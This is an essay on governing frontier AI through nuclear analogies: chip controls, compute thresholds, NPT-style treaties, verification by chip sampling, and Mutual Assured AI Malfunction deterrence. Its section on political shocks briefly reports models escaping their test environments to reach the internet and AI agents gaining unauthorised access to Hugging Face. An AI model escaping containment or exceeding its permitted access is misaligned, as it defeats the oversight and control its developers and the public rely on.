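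Controlling chips would not stop somebody who needs to run only one copy of a model. Sastry and colleagues imagine a biological model that identifies a new pathogen after running briefly on very little hardware. If a single copy can do the damage, then of the measures discussed here, only security before release helps.

### Reactor fuel, bomb fuel and AI

Klyman and Piliero draw a sharp line between civilian and military nuclear work, and they think AI has no comparable line. A model that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A system that writes marketing e-mails can write disinformation just as easily.

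They are right about AI, but the nuclear distinction is partly a convention. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and all of it could be used to make a weapon, given enough material and skill. Uranium's properties do not change abruptly at 20 per cent, but the IAEA's significant quantity of uranium-235 is 75 kilograms below that line and 25 kilograms above it. The agency also estimates that a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb parts, but only 7 to 10 days if it started with highly enriched metal. Specialists still argue about new reactor fuels enriched to just under 20 per cent.

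Plutonium blurs the distinction further. American scientists developed reprocessing to make bombs, and civilian uses came later, when people wrongly feared that cheap uranium would run out, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

The 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment works because most reactors run on fuel enriched to far below it, and because inspectors can measure whether a sample is above or below it. A country can therefore have nuclear electricity while giving up almost nothing except the ability to make a bomb, but it would lose far more by giving up advanced chips.

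Training compute is the nearest substitute. A government can require safety tests for any model that takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then decide what to do based on the results. Exceeding the threshold would be a reason to test a model, not proof that it is dangerous. The tests would burden some harmless models, and small biological models would go untested unless they had their own threshold.

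Another possibility is to let countries use AI without possessing it. A country can import reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant, and the closest AI equivalent is using a frontier model over the internet without having the weights. The provider can leave out the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber skills. But governments may not want to depend on a foreign company that can cut them off. They can also already download open-weight models that are only months behind, whereas nobody gives away enriched uranium.

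### If bombs had needed no scarce material

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had needed no scarce input. He imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes".

In Bostrom's story, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish related work, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. The US government could close physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out what the danger was, and so would scientists abroad. The government could then try to confiscate the materials, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's pessimistic version, society collapses. In his optimistic version,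 many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live without glass or electricity while the police constantly search homes.

The number of people with access matters so much because a few people would use such a weapon whatever happened to them. If each holder has an independent probability q of doing so, the probability that at least one of n holders does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon, the chance that at least one does is about one in 100,000 with nine holders and 63 per cent with a million. Deterrence and diplomacy, which can work on nine governments, cannot work on everyone who owns a battery.

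Training a frontier model does not fit this scenario, because it takes thousands of chips as well as know-how. Running a published model fits much better, since people can download the weights for free and rent the hardware by the hour. *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this comparison directly. The post is right that these models are easy to get, but Bostrom's scenario also requires enormous destructive power, and no open-weight model has shown anything close to that. Bostrom himself leaves open whether any such technology remains to be discovered.

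If a new AI model turns out to be extremely dangerous, its developer can still keep the weights private and sell only monitored access. The imaginary Szilard has no such option, because in his world knowing the idea is enough to make the weapon. Bostrom suggests a similar restriction for biology, where a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need to own the machines that make it. An AI developer can no longer restrict access once somebody publishes or steals the weights, or once a comparable model takes only a handful of chips to train.

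### How long chips will remain a control point

Even at the frontier, developers may not always need one large site for training. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, this can mean moving hundreds of gigabytes per step, so developers put the chips close together and join them with fast connections. Newer algorithms let each group of chips work alone for many steps before combining the results. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, needed about 500 times less communication in its tests.

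Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that such advances have made large training runs on scattered hardware more feasible. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example could be spread over a hundred sites of 320, each drawing about 0.4 megawatts, and none would stand out. A developer could also rent from several cloud companies and keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. The companies would have to share information to notice this.

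So far, developers have done this only with much smaller models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that used chips on different continents to train models with up to 10 billion weights. Training a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. The paper warns that if these methods continue to scale, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade.

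However, spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) conclude that export controls remain relevant even if large training runs become hard to see or shut down. They distinguish between one organisation that splits a run among several data centres and a community whose members each contribute hardware. Export controls can limit the organisation, since it still has to obtain 32,000 chips. They would have little effect on a community whose members already own their chips, although coordinating enough members for a frontier run would be very difficult.

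Developers also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. This makes a training threshold a weaker guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments could together rival a large one without any of them being big enough to detect, and relies instead on controlling the chips themselves. But longer reasoning also helps with control, because if a model is dangerous only when it reasons for a long time on many chips, a thief with a single server gets much less from it.

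Both problems make it more important to know where the chips are. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide register of AI chips, identity checks on buyers, and checks on each chip's location after its sale. One way to check location is to send the chip a coded question and time its answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, unless someone has extracted its secret key and is answering from elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install.

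A location check would expose many smuggled chips, but it wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing or who is renting it. It also needs the owner's cooperation, because a chip disconnected from the internet can't respond. A government could treat a failure to respond as a violation, but only for chips sold on the condition that they respond. The millions of chips already in use were sold without that condition and will remain useful for several more years.

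## Whether a treaty and an inspectorate could work for AI

Governments can make chip owners submit to checks only if the governments agree on the rules and on who does the checking. They tried two approaches for nuclear technology. In 1946 they discussed handing all the dangerous work to an international body but couldn't agree. In 1968 they left the work under national control and settled for promises and inspections, an arrangement that still exists.

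### The plan of 1946

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of advisers how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, supplied many of its ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a system in which countries run their own plants and inspectors visit them, because the same plants can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, and inspectors would constantly have to guess what the owners intended.

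The advisers wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not need to know its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own territory.

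Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators and said that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their bomb project while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Americans would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan without knowing whether the Soviets had stopped. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council did not adopt it.

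In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the period of the Baruch Plan as a rare one in which influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly. According to Hatz's summary, they attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can harm a government's own deliberations as well as its rivals' trust in it. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, though, because Stalin was already building a bomb and the plan would have required him to let foreigners run Soviet nuclear plants.

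### What the NPT exchanged

The NPT requires much less. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. They must also let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The treaty recognises as nuclear states only the five countries that exploded a device before 1967, and they may not help anyone else get the bomb. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

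The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. The Soviets particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, and the Americans feared a world with dozens of nuclear states. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting other countries. Neither had to give up any weapons, so they avoided the dispute over who would disarm first.

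The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature. It started with few inspectors and few countries to inspect, and the NPT later gave it most of its work.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

For its first decades as the treaty's inspectorate, the IAEA mostly checked what governments had declared. This works well against a government that diverts material from its declared stock, but poorly against one that builds an undeclared plant.

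Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared reactor fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere on the site and at other locations. The agency had the right to request special inspections but didn't request any in Iraq. It discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at a team that was photographing lorries full of enrichment equipment.

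The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to deal with this problem. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for microscopic particles, which show how far uranium has been enriched. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

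AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust that nuclear inspectors collect. A data centre that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as before, and the owner can delete the records and move the weights. Inspectors would have to be present during the run, or the chips would have to keep a record that the owner can't change.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The NPT depended on a shared fear, rivals who both gained from restricting others, a limit that inspectors could check, something to offer countries that abstained, and some means of enforcement. AI meets these conditions only partly.

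Both governments say they see risks. Xi told Trump in November that they should "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would be. Nobody has as clear a picture of an AI catastrophe as both superpowers had of nuclear war in the 1960s.

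The second condition is further from being met, because China gains influence when AI spreads and so has little reason to join a group that restricts it. Xi has proposed a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, which The Daily Jagran describes as an alternative to costly Western systems. China might still agree to a ban on spreading a few dangerous abilities, since an AI model that helps terrorists design a pathogen threatens China as much as the United States. Such a ban is more plausible than one on spreading powerful models in general.

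An AI treaty could only partly rely on a limit that inspectors can check. A limit on training compute would have to fall every year, and it would not cover small specialised models.

An AI treaty would have less to offer countries in return for abstaining than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1968, when only a few countries could supply reactors and fuel. A government that refuses to sign an AI treaty can still download a recent open-weight model. The treaty's members would have to offer things that can't be downloaded, such as advanced chips, access to the newest models, or early warning of flaws in a country's software.

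North Korea shows that inspectors can detect a violation that other countries then fail to stop. In 1992 IAEA samples revealed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused a special inspection, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Cutting off AI chips would hurt most countries sooner than nuclear sanctions do, because chips become outdated within years. But nobody can cut off the United States, China makes more of its own chips every year, and both can veto a Security Council resolution. Short of sabotage or war, the main way either could punish the other would be to resume the AI race.

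### Who would be allowed to build what

The main proposals differ in whether they regulate frontier AI, keep it within a group of countries, or stop its development.

The best-known proposal is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict deployment. Individual countries would still decide other questions, such as what an AI may say. The proposal is short and doesn't explain how the authority would deal with a government that refused to cooperate.

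Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace, proposes that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and jointly keep essential inputs from countries outside the arrangement. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of an NPT for AI. As Minval describes it, only countries with sufficiently developed domestic regulation could have powerful chips, and an international agency would certify that regulation.

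In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager discuss what some call an "NPT+", which combines nonproliferation with rules for how the countries that have advanced AI may use it. They warn that it would divide the world into haves and have-nots. They also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, but acknowledge that it would require countries to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that no modern institution resembles it.

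Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the strictest agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's reporting rule, and stop research that brings superintelligence closer. Owners would have to put any cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored site. The small number makes sense if one works out how long such a cluster would need for a banned run. Each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would take

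10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years.

| Proposal | Forbids | Offers | Inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large projects that break safety rules | Permission to continue | Projects above a threshold |
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated frontier development | A share of AI's benefits | Mainly members' own developers |
| NPT+ | Spread to more countries, and certain uses | Peaceful uses, as in the NPT | Compliance with both kinds of rule |
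| Belfield | Advanced chips for countries without certified regulation | Chips for countries that have it | National regulators |
| MIRI | Large training runs and some research | Continued use of existing AI | Nearly all AI chips |

MIRI's researchers admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some risk of authoritarian power. They accept these harms because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Belfield's proposal is easier to begin, since governments already restrict chip exports, but it would do little to slow a country that makes its own chips and regulates its own companies, as the United States does and China increasingly does. Like the NPT, it would therefore mainly constrain countries other than the leading powers.

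### Baker's case that verification is possible

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how countries had checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to ones that arms controllers had already managed. He wrote mostly about AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips.

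Nuclear inspectors had to check compliance without learning secrets. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. An AI inspector would similarly have to learn how much training a company had done without seeing its weights or code.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched the records. If a developer secretly used a fraction f of its chips, and any of those chips would give it away, a sample of n chips would catch it with probability

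1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of a site's chips are being used secretly, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 1 per cent, inspectors need to sample about 300 chips for the same chance. Larger sites hardly need larger samples. In a data centre with 32,000 chips, 5 per cent would be 1,600 chips, enough to exceed MIRI's limit fivefold in 90 days.

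Sampling cannot find undeclared chips, just as inspections in Iraq missed undeclared nuclear activity. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "pause button" therefore includes changes to the chips themselves. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new permit. Other chips could have a built-in limit on total operations, or could exchange data quickly only within a small fixed group, which would make large training runs impractical. These changes would make undeclared chips much less useful. But Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require new hardware, are not ready to use.

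How reliable the checks must be depends on what cheating is worth. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of detection is above

G / (G + L).

If the gain from undetected cheating (G) equals the loss from being caught (L), inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If G is ten times L, they need to catch more than 91 per cent. A country that cheated on New START might have gained a few extra warheads, which would hardly have affected the nuclear balance. A country that believes superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals expects an enormous gain, so even quite good inspections might not deter it.

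Sceptics mostly doubt that AI will stay as visible as it was when Baker wrote. Hatz cites critics who point out that AI is digital, hard to detect, quick to change, and partly developed by people outside government. Treaties can also take years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to conclude START, their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, while AI developers now release new models every few months.

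Baker anticipated part of this objection. He said governments would need to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and to build an incomplete verification system early so they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. His argument is persuasive for large training runs if governments make these preparations. It doesn't help much with small runs or published weights.

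### Private companies and latecomers

Private companies develop most advanced AI, and the essay in Minval argues that they move faster than governments can regulate them. That speed is a serious problem, but private ownership doesn't prevent inspection. IAEA inspectors visit privately owned reactors, because the government that signed the treaty is responsible for every reactor on its territory.

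The chemical industry may be a better precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit private factories that make or use chemicals with military uses. Companies can protect trade secrets by negotiating what the inspectors see. Chemical companies accepted this partly because weapons were a negligible part of their business. An AI company would have to open its most valuable product to inspection, and the inspectors might include citizens of a country whose companies want to copy it. AI companies would also have more money than chemical companies had to lobby against a treaty.

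Countries without frontier developers have a different complaint, about unequal treatment. India refused to join the NPT largely because the treaty let five countries keep their bombs and barred all others from building any. The five promised disarmament in return, and many members think they have broken that promise. Xi has similarly warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran.

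An AI treaty like MIRI's would have the advantage of stopping everyone at the same threshold, including the leaders, whereas the nuclear states kept a weapon that they denied to others. The leaders would still start with better models, and a freeze would preserve their lead, just as the Soviets suspected the Baruch Plan would preserve America's. But China's developers are only months behind, so a freeze would disadvantage China less than the plan would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union, which had no bomb.

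### The missing Hiroshima

Politicians who want an AI treaty also have to persuade voters to worry about a disaster that hasn't happened. Minval's essay notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that escaped their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but the essay argues that they are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight.

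Hiroshima created pressure for an agreement, but the Baruch Plan still failed within eighteen months of the bombing. The early nuclear agreements owed at least as much to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct line for emergencies and banned nuclear tests above ground. They had already been negotiating about tests for five years, so the crisis added urgency to something both partly wanted. India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's programme similarly led to tighter export controls and the Additional Protocol.

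A serious AI accident might help bring about a treaty if governments already had a workable draft and some interest in signing it. But by revealing how powerful AI had become, it could also persuade some governments to race harder, as Hiroshima spurred Stalin to build a bomb. This would be more likely if the disaster looked more like a successful attack than an accident.

Smaller shocks have had modest effects so far. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links growing pressure from US agencies to a series of hacking incidents by AI agents, especially their unauthorised access to the open-source platform Hugging Face in July. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several AI companies.

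### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The plan became more definite when Xi visited Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

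On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, suggests that rivals can share simple safety ideas fairly easily, but that sharing complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. By that standard, the United States and China could exchange general testing methods fairly soon, but would find it much harder to share the details of how their own models fail.

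Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans in control of military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control, and mentioned no limits on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, in TechRadar, says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very difficult to check, since a commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is technically taking part in the decision. Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

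These arrangements resemble the 1963 hotline more than the NPT. They may prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't limit what anyone can build. Even agreements like these take time. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in December that the US and Chinese militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, and that disagreement within the US administration had contributed to the delay. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, but Trump's opposition to controls on superintelligence made a treaty with inspectors an unlikely result.

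At home, Trump has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

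On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed on a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then.

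These auditors could become part of the incomplete early system that Baker recommended, because they would gain experience in checking developers' activities without publishing their secrets. A foreign government would have little reason to trust them yet, because each company hires its own auditor, the accord carries no penalty for ignoring the findings, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

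## Whether states can deter each other from building superintelligence

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to the AI either may build, so some strategists propose relying on threats instead of a treaty. If each government expected the other to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, both might hold back without a formal agreement. The proposal borrows from Cold War nuclear deterrence, but the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

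### What mutual assured destruction rests on

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends on each side having a secure *second strike*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. The probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If the enemy's chance rises to 95 per cent per submarine, that probability drops to 40 per cent, and a reckless enemy might risk an attack.

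Nuclear deterrence also requires that the victim of an attack know whom to retaliate against. With missiles this is usually easy, since satellites and radar show where they came from. Each side must know roughly what the other can do, because a weapon can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Retaliation must also do more damage than any government would accept. In the 1960s, McNamara's Defense Department took this to mean killing about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry.

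Strategists still disagree about how reliable this arrangement is. Ford (2026) describes a long-running division between an "easy" school, which thinks the requirements of stable deterrence are simple to meet, and a "difficult" school, which disagrees.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters only the use of nuclear weapons. It did not stop the two superpowers from having more than 60,000 warheads between them in the mid-1980s, or China from building its first bomb when both superpowers could have destroyed the country. A threat meant to stop a rival from building something has to take effect much earlier than one meant to stop the rival from using it.

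### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a threat of this kind, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy them. Either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, so rivals would disable the project before it was finished.

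Part of the danger is that superintelligence might undermine mutual assured destruction (MAD). *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, combined with space sensors, drones and other technologies, already makes it possible to track submarines and mobile missiles that used to be safe because they moved. Iskander Rehman, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects AI to help those who hide as well, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine. He predicts a faster contest between hiding and finding, in which no advantage lasts long. But a government that feared for its submarines might act before it knew whether he was right.

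The event that should trigger a response is a "destabilizing" AI project, one that amounts to a bid for dominance. The clearest example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors. Human researchers who use AI as an assistant do not cross this line. Responses would rise in steps:

1. spying on the project;
2. covert sabotage;
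3. open cyberattacks;
4. physical strikes on data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and find ways to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They would also like inspections, so that governments don't have to rely on spies alone.

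Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr says that this inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and think critics make too much of it.

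*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objects that victims of sabotage may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, since fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. This is a good answer for the threat as a whole, but it fits badly with the ladder of responses, because a small attack works as a warning only if the victim knows who is warning it and about what.

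### When the threat would be enough

A simple condition shows what MAIM needs. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth V to a government and costs C. Rivals detect it in time with probability d, and their sabotage then works with probability s. If it works, the bidder loses the prize and suffers a further penalty K, such as damage to its other data centres. Sabotage stops the bid with probability d × s, so the bidder expects

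(1 − ds)V − dsK − C.

A calculating government holds back when this is below zero, that is, when

(1 − ds)V < dsK + C.

Let V be 100, C be 10 and K be 20. If d and s are both 0.5, the left side is 75 and the right side is 15, so the government goes ahead. If both are 0.9, the left side is 19 and the right side is 26.2, and the government holds back.

The threat works when ds exceeds (V − C)/(V + K). The table shows how reliable detection and sabotage must be in combination for several values of the prize V and the penalty K, with the cost C still at 10.

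| Value of the prize (V) | Penalty (K) | Chance of stopping the bid must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 57% |
| 100 | 20 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 97% |

The more a state expects to gain from superintelligence, the harder it is to deter from building it. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, as MAIM's supporters fear, a rival's threat has to be almost certain to work or carry a very large penalty. If the gain would be modest, deterrence is easier, but rivals have less reason to make the threat.

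Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country would gain a decisive advantage, because Chinese and American developers are only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, and no single project to confer dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that it won't. This is one of the main disagreements in the debate, and no evidence can yet settle it.

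The condition also sets the value of holding back at zero, but a government that holds back may still lose to a rival. In the example with d and s at 0.9, a government that bids expects to lose 7.2. If holding back carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 because the rival gets there first, the expected loss is 10, so bidding is better. To hold back, each government therefore has to be about 93 per cent sure that the threat will stop the other one too.

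A bidder might also lose control of its own superintelligence. Leaders who took this risk seriously would value the prize less, which would make them easier to deter. The condition also assumes that the bidder estimates d, s and K correctly and that the rival will carry out its threat. Leaders who wrongly believe their project is well hidden will go ahead whatever the true values are.

### Seeing a bid in time

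Rehman recounts that weather aircraft fitted with paper filters detected the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, by collecting radioactive particles from it. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence at first. A new superintelligence would leave no such trace, and Rehman thinks people, perhaps including its own developers, might take some time to agree that it had arrived.

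Governments can count a rival's chips and data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years. There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies and laboratories developing frontier models.

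A government can miss a real bid, which lowers d, or attack a harmless project, for example after mistaking a national cloud service's large chip order for a bid for superintelligence. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they remove the reward for restraint. In the example with d and s at 0.9, a government that bids loses 7.2 on average. If a government that abstains still has a 40 per cent chance of suffering the penalty of 20, it loses 8 on average, so it does better to bid.

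MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives David Abecassis's views and not necessarily the institute's, adds that a foreign government would be trying to judge something that developers can't judge themselves. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A model that writes software well is probably also useful for AI research, so a company can approach a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, without intending to. If each model does a little more of the research than the last, no single step clearly crosses a threshold. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, also questions whether a distinct threshold exists.

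Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everybody notices when a power grid fails, so only the threshold is vague. A government watching a foreign AI company would be unsure both where the threshold is and whether the company has crossed it.

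Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give governments enough leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a government would use the threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry it out. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that is closer to blackmail. Spying is less demanding, but Arnold points out that an agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, and that the rival may plant false information to seem less advanced than it is.

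Detection must also come early enough to act on. Suppose a secret recursion has the same chance of exposure every month, and spies take four months on average to discover one. The chance that they discover it within T months is

1 − e^(−T/4).

The value of d is 95 per cent if the recursion lasts a year and 22 per cent if it lasts a month. If the prize is 100, the penalty is 20 and s is 0.9, deterrence requires d to be above 83 per cent, so the recursion would have to last more than seven months. The government would then need more time to decide what to do.

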